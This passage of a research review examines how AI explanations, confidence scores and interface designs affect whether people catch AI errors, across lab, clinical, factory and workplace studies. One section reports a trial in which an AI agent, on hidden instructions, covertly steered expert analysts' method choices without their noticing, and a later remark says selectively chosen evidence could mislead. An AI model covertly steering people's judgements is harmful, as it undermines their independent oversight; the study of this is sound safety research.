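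Other features of the design probably made the errors easier to find. Because each participant saw the same problem six times, a sound version could reveal the error in a flawed one. The researchers planted only wrong calculations and false premises, not omissions, which Park and colleagues found were the hardest errors to notice. The 95.5% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often readers would spot a missing step. For the factual questions, the researchers planted errors in only two of the formats, so the mix of tasks differed between rows.

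Whether length matters is even less clear. In Palod and colleagues' study, people made slightly more correct judgements with full traces than with summaries (60.4% against 56.2%), but a summary also leaves out content that a reader might use. None of these experiments varied a trace's length while keeping its steps and mistake the same.

### Persuasion or checking?

Fluent text might persuade people whether or not it is true, but that would explain only some of these results. It would explain why Theta's explanations and GPT-4o's neutral explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. It doesn't explain why people with ChatGPT-5's explanations corrected more errors on the logic questions, why contradictions made people less willing to believe Theta, or why people agreed no more with extremely persuasive text than with neutral text.

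The alternative is that text helps when readers can test its claims against something in front of them. This applies Fok and Weld's argument about verification to prose, and it fits the results better:

| Task | What readers could test the text against | Effect on catching wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Logic questions | The passage and the four options | Caught more |
| Factual answers with contradictions | Other statements in the same text | Caught more |
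| Factual answers with consistent explanations | Their own knowledge | Caught fewer |
| Incomes and exam results | The facts about the person, but not whether those facts predict the outcome | Probably caught fewer |
| Visual puzzles | The puzzle, after turning words into shapes | No clear change |

Like Fok and Weld's table, this one has the weakness of sorting experiments whose results were already known. The visual puzzles show the risk. The whole puzzle was on the screen, so they would count against the idea if not for the mismatch between words and shapes.

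Having material to check an explanation against is also not enough, because readers have to know which claim to test and then take the trouble to test it. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people had the full logic question in front of them, and explanations written by a researcher still did not significantly improve their accuracy. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, readers could compare the reasoning with the picture, but a third of them did not notice that the reasoning included details that were not in the picture.

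Both accounts can be true, because the same explanation may persuade one reader and help another check the answer. Researchers could test this directly by giving everyone the same questions, answers and explanations, but showing only half of them the passages that the explanations discuss. If explanations persuade only because they are fluent, both groups should accept the same number of wrong answers.

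### When there is no single right answer

In all of these experiments, researchers could score people against a correct answer or a planted flaw. Much professional work involves choosing between two defensible options, and in those cases people can't catch an error by comparing the advice with the facts.

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial of such choices. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran the trial on its own product. Its *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) presents the trial as a test of the common assumption that experts still make the decisions that matter when an AI agent does the work.

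Fifty professional analysts with experience in estimating cause and effect from data studied a farm advisory service run by a fictional cooperative. They had to estimate how much the service raised productivity and recommend whether to expand or close it. They worked for about an hour with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs. According to the German site KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent used the model Claude Opus 4.8.

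The analysts made four decisions about method, including whether to measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and which of two standard methods to use for comparing farms (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). For each decision, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to make an honest case for that option, never to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know about the coin flips.

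Analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if they had ignored it. Those who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed.

The agent's preference for expanding or closing the service had a weaker direct effect on the recommendation, moving it by 17 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.069). But the recommendation also depended on the earlier choices of method. In an unplanned analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations from the coin flips for those four choices alone, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common recommendation. An analyst could thus resist the agent's view on the final question and still reach a conclusion largely determined by the coin flips.

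The main effect is far too large to be an accident of a small sample. KIberblick notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started, but this is a minor weakness when the effect is this big. A more serious limit is that no group received a recommendation without arguments, so the trial can't show how much of the agent's influence came from the arguments.

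It also doesn't show that the analysts were wrong to follow the agent. Someone who sees little difference between two sound methods loses nothing by using the one the agent suggests. The agent also seems to have improved the work in other respects. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology site, 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent, and the median analysis took 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with the agent.

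Afterwards, analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. A manager who read those justifications would see sensible professional reasons, with no sign that the agent would have argued equally well for the other option if a coin flip had selected it. If several teams used an agent that favored the same options, their matching conclusions could also look like independent confirmation.

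## What happens when professionals use explanations in their own work?

The effect of explanations on professionals' work has ranged from a large gain in accuracy to worse decisions. Factory workers looking for visible defects did much better with a heatmap than with the AI's score alone. At a fashion company, staff who decided how much stock to send to each shop did worse with a model they could understand than with one they couldn't. In medicine, most of the benefit has usually come from the AI's prediction, with explanations adding a little more.

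### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

The most favourable result comes from the experiment Senoner and colleagues ran at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, with all the available workers from one shift. The workers already knew the circuit boards used in the experiment, and the 48 people in the analysis had an average of 13.8 years' experience. Workers with heatmaps reached a balanced accuracy of 96.3%, compared with 88.6% for those who saw only the AI's score and 95.6% for the AI alone.

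The researchers then ran a similar experiment with 113 radiologists in the United States, who looked for lung lesions (patches of abnormal tissue) in 50 chest X-rays. The radiologists' balanced accuracy was 83.8% with heatmaps and 79.1% without, a gain of 4.7 percentage points (95% interval 1.1 to 8.3). The AI alone scored 82.2%. As in the factory experiment, heatmaps made no significant difference to speed, and radiologists took just over ten seconds per X-ray.

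These effects are large for this field. Judging from the standard errors, the gains were roughly 1.0 standard deviation in the factory and 0.5 among the radiologists, compared with the average of 0.09 in Haag's meta-analysis.

Most of the improvement came from people accepting good advice more often. The AI's accuracy figures imply that it was wrong about only five of the 200 circuit boards, missing two defective ones and flagging three that were faultless. It was also wrong about five of the 50 X-rays, with two missed lesions and three false alarms. Combining these numbers with how often people followed the AI gives the average number of mistakes per person:

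| | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Factory, score only | 12.7 of 195 | 0.7 of 5 |
| Factory, score and heatmap | 2.7 of 195 | 0.2 of 5 |
| Radiology, score only | 12.4 of 45 | 2.1 of 5 |
| Radiology, score and heatmap | 8.1 of 45 | 2.5 of 5 |

In the factory, heatmaps prevented about ten rejections of correct AI advice per worker, but only about one acceptance of wrong advice for every two workers. Workers with heatmaps overruled 96.9% of the AI's errors, compared with 86.4% for workers without them. That difference is statistically significant, but it depends on how people judged five boards.

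With heatmaps, the radiologists overruled 50.8% of the AI's errors, compared with 57.7% without them. They were still more accurate overall because they also rejected less of its correct advice. Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, while the AI alone found 71.4%, but they also reported lesions in many healthy lungs. Heatmaps reduced these false alarms by about four per radiologist.

The radiologists with heatmaps did slightly better than the AI on balanced accuracy, which gives the seven X-rays with lesions as much weight as the 43 without. But if every X-ray counts equally, they were right about 79% of the time and the AI 90%. Senoner and colleagues argue that missing a lesion is worse than sending a healthy patient for another scan, a view that favours the radiologists.

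In both experiments, 14% of the images showed a defect or lesion, more than these professionals would normally see. The researchers point out that everyone saw the same images, so the higher rate probably didn't distort the comparison between the groups. But a factory's gain from explanations could be different in normal production, where faults are rarer and workers may expect to find none.

### Why a marked defect is easy to check

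The factory used an unusually helpful kind of heatmap. It marked the places where a board seemed to differ from a faultless one, and the worker had a picture of a faultless board on the same screen. If the heatmap marked a corner, the worker could compare that corner in the two pictures and see at once if a component was missing. A single defect was enough to scrap a board, so the worker could then reject it without inspecting the rest.

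The heatmap therefore comes close to the explanations that Fok and Weld recommend, which people can check quickly, but only for boards with a marked defect. Confirming that a board has no defects still requires inspecting all of it, and people in the chocolate-factory experiment by Müller and colleagues ended that kind of search early.

A mark on an X-ray also tells a radiologist where to look, but recognising a lesion is harder than noticing a missing component. Lesions are often small, and the radiologists had no picture of the same patient's healthy lungs for comparison. If the AI marks a harmless shadow, a radiologist may look straight at it and still not be sure the AI is wrong. This may be why heatmaps helped the factory workers catch the AI's errors but didn't help the radiologists.

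If the heatmap helps mainly because of the comparison with a faultless board, it should also help people without factory experience. Senoner and colleagues repeated the task with members of the public on Amazon Mechanical Turk and found that heatmaps improved their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, nearly as much as the 7.7 points for factory workers. How well people can use this explanation therefore seems to depend only slightly on expert knowledge.

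The workers may also have followed the AI more closely because the heatmap made it seem more competent. Nobody had told them how accurate it was, only that it could make mistakes and that a score below 90 suggested a defect. Those who saw only the score did worse than the AI, so any display that persuaded them to follow it more closely would have helped. The experiment can separate this effect from better checking only through the few cases in which the AI was wrong.

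### Stock allocation at a fashion company

The most unfavourable result comes from *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022), a study of employees at Tapestry, the American company that owns the fashion brands Coach and Kate Spade. These employees decide how many of each product to send to each shop. A shop loses sales if it runs out of a product, but any extra stock it holds might have sold elsewhere.

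The employees, called allocators, received recommendations from two models, each used for half of the decisions. One was interpretable, meaning that a person could directly follow how it worked. It calculated a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales, according to Brown's article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*. The other was a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales along with information such as promotions and holidays.

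DeStefano and colleagues found that when allocators felt very uncertain about demand, they accepted more recommendations from the machine-learning model and made better decisions with it than they did with an interpretable model, even though the two models performed about equally well. Overruling the interpretable model led to more products running out, fewer items sold and lower revenue.

To find out why, the researchers held 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of whom made allocation decisions. They concluded that the cause was "overconfident troubleshooting", in which allocators who got a surprising recommendation from the simple model looked for the reason, made up a story that connected the sales figures to the result, and overruled the model because they overestimated how well they understood the situation.

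An invented example shows how this can happen. A shop sold 10, 12 and 20 handbags in the last three weeks, and the model gives these weeks weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5:

0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 12 + 0.5 × 20 = 15.6

The model recommends sending 16 bags. The allocator can see that the last week's sales raised the figure, decides that a group of tourists must have caused the jump, and sends 11. That may be right, but sales rise and fall for many reasons, and people can easily think of a cause for almost any jump. If the recommendation came from the machine-learning model instead, the allocator would have no formula to examine.

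Overruling a model is sometimes right. For example, an allocator who knows that the shop will close for repairs next week should change either model's figure. Overruling is a mistake when people use a visible calculation to justify dismissing sales that the model correctly counted.

A Siemens factory worker could see within seconds whether a component was missing, but an allocator can't check the recommendation when making the decision. The formula shows exactly where the number came from, but only future sales will show whether it was a good one. Even sales are an imperfect test, because a shop may sell out after a rush that no sensible forecast would have included.

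### The part played by colleagues

Allocators also had a reason to trust the machine-learning model that was unrelated to how it worked: they knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test it. DeStefano and colleagues call this "social proofing the algorithm". People who are unsure what to do often follow others they think know more, and these colleagues had the same knowledge and experience as the allocators.

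A colleague's approval can be useful evidence, because someone who has tested a model on familiar products knows something about how often it is right, and the formula doesn't show that. But approval could lead people to accept a poor model if the colleague tested it badly.

The researchers attributed the higher acceptance to the combination of colleagues' involvement and a model that allocators couldn't question. The two models also used different information. The study therefore compares two complete systems and doesn't isolate the effect of being able to see how a model works.

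Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, did isolate that effect, but with online workers in place of professionals. The analysis covered 609 people who played the manager of a bread shop and decided each day how many loaves to order before knowing the demand. Most of them got help from an AI for 30 rounds. In each round they first chose an amount themselves, then saw the AI's recommendation and decided which to use. Everyone with AI help had the same algorithm, but different groups saw different information about it:

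| Information about the AI | Share of rounds in which people used its recommendation |
|---|---|
| General information only | 45.2% |
| Why it makes its recommendations | 46.5% |
| How it calculates them, step by step | 39.9% |
| Both why and how | 35.7% |
| Its total profit so far, beside the person's own | 48.2% |

After adjusting for people's initial trust in AI and for how much demand varied, Altintas and colleagues found that explaining the calculation reduced use of the AI by about seven percentage points, though this was not significant at the usual 5% level. Explaining both the calculation and the reasons behind it reduced use by about nine points, which was significant. The researchers suggest that seeing the calculation led to "computational overconfidence", in which people thought they could work out a better order themselves. Only 8.5% of participants earned more than the AI,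 and following it every time would have raised profits by about 10% on average.

This supports the idea that people overrule a model more often when they can see how it works, even without influence from colleagues. It doesn't show whether uncertainty makes the problem worse, which the Tapestry result suggests it might. People used the AI more when demand varied widely, but the effect of the explanations didn't differ significantly between steady and variable demand.

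*Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) provides a more direct test with professionals. It reports a field experiment that ran at a European public employment agency from October 2019 to June 2020. Counsellors who registered a jobseeker saw an algorithm's risk assessment and either kept it or replaced it with their own. One group also saw a SHAP attribution showing the six facts that had contributed most to the assessment. The paper concludes that explanations can introduce biases and make people more confident in some options than in others, however accurate the algorithm is. Like the Tapestry study, it is a reason to measure the decisions themselves, because people may use an accurate model's explanations badly.

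### Doctors gain more from the prediction

In two medical studies that measured the effects of the AI's prediction and its explanation separately, the prediction helped doctors much more. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) covers one of them, a study of 35 neurosurgeons. In the other, *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), ten clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images.

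| | Without AI | With the AI's prediction | With an explanation added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosurgeons' accuracy | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Average error in estimating fetal age | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |

In both studies, about 85% of the total improvement came from the prediction. The further reduction of 1.4 days in the ultrasound study could easily be due to chance, because the clinicians' results varied widely.

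Explanations may help doctors more when a task lies outside their specialty. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that gave advice on chest X-rays to radiologists and to doctors in internal and emergency medicine. Some of the advice came with a mark on the X-ray showing where the abnormality was. The researchers told some doctors that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from a human.

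The marks made the non-specialists more accurate, bringing them roughly level with the radiologists. They did not significantly change the radiologists' accuracy, probably because radiologists find most abnormalities without help, though they seemed to help the radiologists on one difficult case. Only the non-specialists rated advice more highly when it came with a mark.

Gaube and colleagues showed that a mark can help a non-specialist recognise a correct diagnosis. All of the advice was correct, so they did not test whether a mark would help the same doctor notice a wrong one. Non-specialists might be more likely than specialists to miss a wrong diagnosis, because they know less about what else a marked area could be.

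Heatmaps did help the radiologists in Senoner and colleagues' experiment, so specialists can benefit from explanations. The AI was sometimes wrong, and without heatmaps the radiologists rejected more than a quarter of its correct advice, so they had a lot of room to improve. The two experiments also used different X-rays and kinds of marks, so it isn't clear which difference explains the results.

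### The same explanation helped some clinicians and hindered others

Averages can hide large differences between people. In Chanda and colleagues' study, for example, 20 of 76 dermatologists did worse when the AI's diagnoses came with explanations. Nicolson and colleagues examined such differences more closely.

Nine of the ten participants were sonographers, who specialise in ultrasound, and the tenth was a doctor training in obstetrics. Each judged 65 images without AI, 65 with the AI's estimate, and 65 with the estimate and an explanation. The explanation compared parts of the image with parts of images from the AI's training data. A clinician could read it as "this looks like a 30-week fetus I have seen before".

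Some clinicians became more accurate when they saw the explanations, and others became less accurate. The effect on how often they agreed with the AI also varied. One clinician agreed with its estimates in 49% of cases without explanations and 98% with them, while another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. Two agreed every time, with or without explanations.

The researchers could not use age, experience or previous opinions about AI to predict who would benefit from the explanations. But participants who afterwards rated the explanations as helpful tended to have improved, with a correlation of 0.74 between the rating and the reduction in error. In several other experiments, helpfulness ratings were a poor guide to whether explanations helped. Nicolson and colleagues also cite earlier work on prescribing in which doctors' ratings of an explanation didn't match its influence on their decisions.

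Participants' comments suggest one reason for the split. Some said the explanations helped them make an estimate or understand the AI. Others found them confusing, and one lost interest in what the algorithm "thought". The researchers suspect that the explanations put people off when the AI's comparisons didn't resemble their own way of judging an image.

The individual differences may be smaller than they look. With only ten people, a few unusually good or bad results can look like a pattern. Everyone also went through the stages in the same order, and no group repeated the task without explanations, so some of the changes may be ordinary variation between sessions. For instance, someone who did badly in the second stage would probably improve in the third anyway.

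The task wasn't quite the clinicians' normal work either, because they usually estimate fetal age from measurements and here they had to do it by eye. The AI's average error was 9.4 days, so most of them would have done better by copying its estimates. When shown explanations, clinicians ignored a better estimate from the AI more than twice as often as they relied on a worse one.

Confidence rose slightly with explanations, from 3.33 to 3.39 on a five-point scale, but trust in the AI did not. Participants' average comfort with the idea of using such systems in their own clinics fell from 4.30 before the study to 3.50 after it. A hospital that introduces explanations to win over its staff might instead make them more reluctant to use AI.

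### How good are the medical studies?

Many of the medical studies are too small or too loosely designed to settle the question. Ud Din and colleagues searched five databases up to November 2025 and found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. They call this evidence "methodologically fragile". They excluded 90 papers at the final screening stage because no health professional had evaluated the explanations.

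The review rated a study as high-risk if fewer than ten clinicians took part, regardless of its other strengths. Studies with 10 to 19 clinicians could not be rated below moderate risk. Ud Din and colleagues acknowledge that these cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary, but the cut-offs guard against treating the habits of a few doctors as typical of a profession. Under this rule, the ultrasound study would only just avoid a high-risk rating.

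*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a test in which three radiologists assessed 912 CT images without heatmaps and then again with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% and their reading time fell by about 25%. But they were seeing the same images a second time, so familiarity alone could have made them faster and more accurate. Three people also can't represent radiologists in general.

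Other studies don't test how people perform with a model's prediction but no explanation. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, 20 doctors predicted how patients with lung cancer would fare, first alone and then with a model's prediction and SHAP attributions. Their accuracy in predicting whether treatment would control the disease rose from 57% to 65%, but the study can't show whether the attributions contributed to this improvement.

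*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, found that 76 of 87 studies comparing people with and without AI reported a benefit from AI. Many of the systems it covered gave explanations or showed uncertainty, but the effects of these features were sometimes good and sometimes bad.

Ud Din and colleagues see some promise in explanations that use similar cases or medical concepts. Several of the studies linked these to better decisions as well as better opinions of the system. Feature attributions more often improved clinicians' opinions, but their effects on decisions were less clear. Similar cases also had an advantage in Chen and colleagues' experiment, but the two strongest medical examples here don't fit the pattern. Heatmaps made radiologists more accurate in Senoner and colleagues' study, while comparisons with earlier images brought no significant gain in the ultrasound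 study. Both kinds of explanation therefore still need larger tests that include a group shown only the AI's predictions.

### Reviewing AI-written code

Checking an AI's output has become a large part of some jobs. Software developers increasingly receive whole pieces of code from AI systems and have to decide whether to use them. In a 2025 survey of more than 49,000 developers by the website Stack Overflow, 84% said they used or planned to use AI tools.

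Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026), in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, interviewed 21 people at a large Danish software company a year after it began introducing AI tools. Participants described more mental effort and a heavier workload. To take responsibility for AI-written code, they had to understand it well enough to defend it, which meant reconstructing decisions they would have made themselves if they had written it. They also described anxiety about being accountable for the AI's work and less satisfaction with their own work.

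These interviews are about the burden of checking AI output, not the effect of explanations. Alami and colleagues did not time the reviews or compare reviews of the same code with and without an explanation. But the burden can exist even among people who accept the technology. The researchers found little opposition to AI itself, and people reported the burden whether they used AI occasionally or delegated whole tasks to it.

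The *GDPval* figures imply that review takes 28% of the original working time. Reviewing code could take much more or less than that, depending on the code's length and how well the developer knows the rest of the program.

The factory result suggests what a useful explanation of code might look like. Suppose an AI changes a program to stop it crashing when a customer leaves the name field blank. It could point to the changed line and supply a test that submits a blank name. The developer could run the test in seconds on the old and new versions of the program. The test would confirm the repair but not show whether the change had broken something else, just as a marked defect doesn't show that the rest of a circuit board is sound. A long account of the whole change would give the developer more to read, and they would still have to check it against the code.

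Employers also influence whether people have time for these checks. The Danish company encouraged staff to measure their use of AI against a "maturity model", and Alami and colleagues found that pressure to adopt the tools and unclear rules made the psychological strain worse. They recommend that companies treat checking as real work and stop tying expectations about AI to measurements of individual employees. Otherwise, a developer who spends an hour finding a fault in AI-written code may look less productive than a colleague who accepts it unchecked.

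## Which ways of presenting explanations reduce errors or effort?

Making people think before they see an AI's advice can lead them to accept wrong advice less often, but it has not clearly raised their overall accuracy. Some designs that people like have the opposite effect. For example, people check an assistant's answer less when it first asks about their preferences. The best evidence of a lasting benefit is for a design that gives people an explanation without a recommendation.

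### Making people think first

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that interrupts a quick, automatic judgement so that the person has to reason about the case. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, which use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested the idea on AI advice about meals. Participants saw a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. Each choice had about ten options. A simulated AI found the right ingredient 75% of the time. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised and its four best replacements, with the carbohydrates saved and flavour similarity of each.

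Some people saw this advice and explanation immediately. Three forcing designs delayed it:

- Answer first: people made both choices alone, then saw the advice and could change their answer.
- Wait: a message said that the AI was processing the image, and the advice appeared after 30 seconds.
- Ask: the advice appeared only if people clicked a button.

The analysis covered 199 people, each of whom used two designs. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the table combines them:

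| | No AI | Explanation shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right ingredient and best replacement, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Right ingredient and best replacement, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

When the AI was wrong, people with a forcing design picked the right ingredient more than three times as often as people who saw the explanation immediately. The forcing group accepted the AI's wrong ingredient 48% of the time, compared with 64% for the other group. But people without AI did much better than either group on those meals.

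Forcing did not improve accuracy across all the meals. Since a quarter of the AI's advice was wrong, the average scores work out to people with forcing designs picking the right ingredient about 67% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 72% for people who saw the explanation immediately. This rough estimate suggests that people with forcing designs made less use of good advice, although they caught more errors.

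People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), though no more mentally demanding. They trusted these designs slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them often, but both differences could be due to chance. The experiment did not measure decision times. A 30-second wait per case would add 100 minutes over 200 cases.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos also split participants by need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys demanding thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among high scorers and from 3% to 6% among low scorers, but only the first increase was significant. The researchers concluded that forcing might widen the gap between the two groups. However, both groups improved by similar amounts at picking the right ingredient, so the evidence for unequal benefits is mixed.

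Forcing has also failed in other tasks. In an experiment in *AI Watchdog* (2026), 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs did not reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), people had to write their own response before seeing the AI's. This did not offset the harm that the AI's false statements did to the quality of their work. People relied on the AI more when they could skip the writing step, and the researchers suspect that they were making up for the effort it had taken elsewhere. But the same pattern would appear if the step simply made people rely on the AI less.

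Another way to make people think is to give them only part of an explanation and let them work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested this with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions than no explanation did, but full explanations worked even better. This fits Fok and Weld's argument about verification, because a complete path is easier to check than an unfinished one.

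### Advice before or after a first answer

Asking people to answer before they see the AI's recommendation adds little time when they are in no hurry, but noticeably more when they are under time pressure. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) gave people logic puzzles about prescribing medicines to sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own set of rules linking symptoms to medicines. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Its explanation named an intermediate symptom that led to the recommendation, and people could check this against the rules.

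In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Some saw timers that suggested 60 seconds per puzzle, plus 20 seconds to revise a first answer. Choosing a second-best medicine earned half a point.

| | Average score | Time per puzzle | Second-best or wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No timers, advice shown immediately | 77% | 76 seconds | 41% |
| No timers, own answer first | 79% | 79 seconds | 36% |
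| Timers, advice shown immediately | 74% | 41 seconds | 59% |
| Timers, own answer first | 76% | 55 seconds | 44% |

Without timers, the order made no significant difference to score, time or acceptance of poor advice. With timers, people who saw the advice immediately were 14 seconds faster but accepted more poor advice. Their scores were still not significantly lower, partly because people who reject a poor medicine still have to work out which one is best.

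People under time pressure who answered first earned about 23% fewer points per minute. If their two-point advantage in score was real, each extra point took 14 / 0.02 = 700 seconds, or nearly 12 minutes. That extra time might be justified in an emergency ward but not in a warehouse. Every group that received AI advice also saw an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether the explanation was worth reading.

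Whether people should answer before seeing the AI's advice may depend on the person. Swaroop and colleagues split participants into two halves by how often they accepted poor advice, and looked at a group in which the order varied from puzzle to puzzle. Under time pressure, answering first raised accuracy on hard puzzles from 55% to 70% for the half that accepted poor advice more often. On the same puzzles, the other half did about as well in either order and were faster when they saw the advice immediately. People's behaviour in the first ten minutes predicted their behaviour in the next ten, so software could in principle identify who should answer first.

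However, varying the order has a drawback. Without timers, people accepted more poor advice when advice came immediately on only some puzzles than when it came immediately on all of them. The analysis of individuals was exploratory, and the researchers have not yet tested a system that adapts to each person.

### Showing confidence in place of reasons

A confidence score is quicker to read than most explanations. If it is calibrated, about 80% of the recommendations with a score of 80% are correct. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang et al., 2020) tested calibrated scores with 72 people who predicted whether others earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases, each person judged 40 more. They made their own prediction first and then chose between it and the AI's. Some also saw a message saying how often the AI was right about similar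 people, such as eight times out of ten.

People who saw the AI's confidence scores chose its prediction more often when the score was above 80%. At lower levels, the scores made little difference. People who didn't see the scores trusted the AI about equally at every confidence level. The scores therefore helped people see which predictions deserved more trust, but they did not make the final decisions more accurate.

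Zhang and colleagues suggest that the same cases were hard for both people and the AI. Working alone, people were right 65% of the time on average and the AI 75%, and people were less accurate at every level of the AI's confidence. Someone who doubted a low-confidence prediction therefore had no better answer. When the AI was confident, people mostly agreed with it already. Confidence scores might help more when the person has information the AI lacks, as when a home buyer has seen that the roof is ruined.

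The evidence is thin because the researchers spread the 72 people over eight versions of the task. They also tested feature attributions in place of scores, but with only nine people, which is too few for a useful comparison. In the meal experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, showing some people the AI's confidence beside the explanation whenever the AI was uncertain made no significant difference. Probabilities showed some promise in Cohen and colleagues' visual puzzles, but not in their logic questions.

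### Showing the evidence

People may judge an AI's answer better if they can read the material behind it as well as the AI's argument. In *Show me the evidence*, 208 people each assessed an AI's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites, such as the claim that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. Each verdict came with a certainty percentage and two boxes that opened to show the documents the AI had used. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and the third read text that only restated the verdict and the percentage.

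In early trials, people had to decide whether a claim was true, and they often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers therefore changed the question to whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research, and set a limit of five minutes per claim. Half of the AI's verdicts were wrong.

| | Explained its certainty | Explained its verdict | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts used | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
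| Wrong verdicts used | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| People who opened every document | 55% | 57% | 83% |
| Helpfulness of the explanation (out of 5) | 3.80 | 3.88 | 3.32 |

The explanations made no significant difference to how often people used right or wrong verdicts. In each group, people used a right verdict or declined a wrong one about 69% of the time. People who had explanations opened fewer documents, so the explanations may have saved some reading. But the explanations also took time to read, and the researchers did not compare how long people spent on each claim.

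All but three of the 208 people opened at least one document, whereas in earlier studies people followed between 10% and 28% of the links in an AI's answers. The researchers think the documents were easier to consult because they were on the same screen. Kim and colleagues found that sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, but if few people in that study also read the sources, the name of a respectable website may have had as much influence as the content.

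The experiment can't show how much the evidence improved people's decisions, because all three groups had it, but it does show that people can misjudge other information on the screen. Participants used 62.6% of the verdicts with a certainty above 50% and 46.5% of the others, although the researchers had balanced the claims so that verdicts with high certainty were no more likely to be right. Some participants also found documents more credible because they contained statistics, even though they couldn't see the documents' sources. An AI that chose its evidence selectively might therefore mislead people as effectively as one that argued badly.

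### The case for and against each option

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that cognitive forcing isn't enough. It makes people engage with the explanation, but the explanation still covers only the option the machine chose, so someone who rejects that option gets no help with the others. Miller proposes "evaluative AI", which gives the evidence for and against each option and makes no recommendation.

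For example, a doctor might suspect pneumonia in a patient with a cough. An ordinary system would display "heart failure" and the reasons for that diagnosis. Miller's system would let the doctor look up the evidence for and against pneumonia, and then for and against heart failure. The doctor would have no single answer to anchor on and would learn something useful about both possibilities. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), on decision support for pilots, describes similar calls for systems that depend less on recommendations. One argument is that reducing a complex decision to a single piece of advice loses too much.

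The obvious drawback is reading time, since a doctor who wanted the full picture on three possible diagnoses would have to read six lists of evidence. With Miller's design, people also lose the main advantage of an accurate AI, which is that they usually do better by following it.

Benk and Miller ran the closest test of this idea. Leaving out the recommendation did not change accuracy but made people look for more evidence before deciding. That extra effort is worthwhile only if it prevents rare, serious mistakes. Palod and colleagues gave people arguments for and against an answer, but this is a weaker test because people still saw which answer the AI had chosen.

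### Questions before the answer

Chatbots increasingly ask users a question or two before answering. These questions affect how closely people check the answer, though they are not explanations themselves. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or planning a trip. Each task came with three firm requirements. For half of the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences and then followed those preferences in its answer. Each person saw three answers, two of which each broke one requirement.

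| | No questions | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the answer | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Right answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Satisfaction (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Mental demand (out of 7) | 3.8 | 3.6 |

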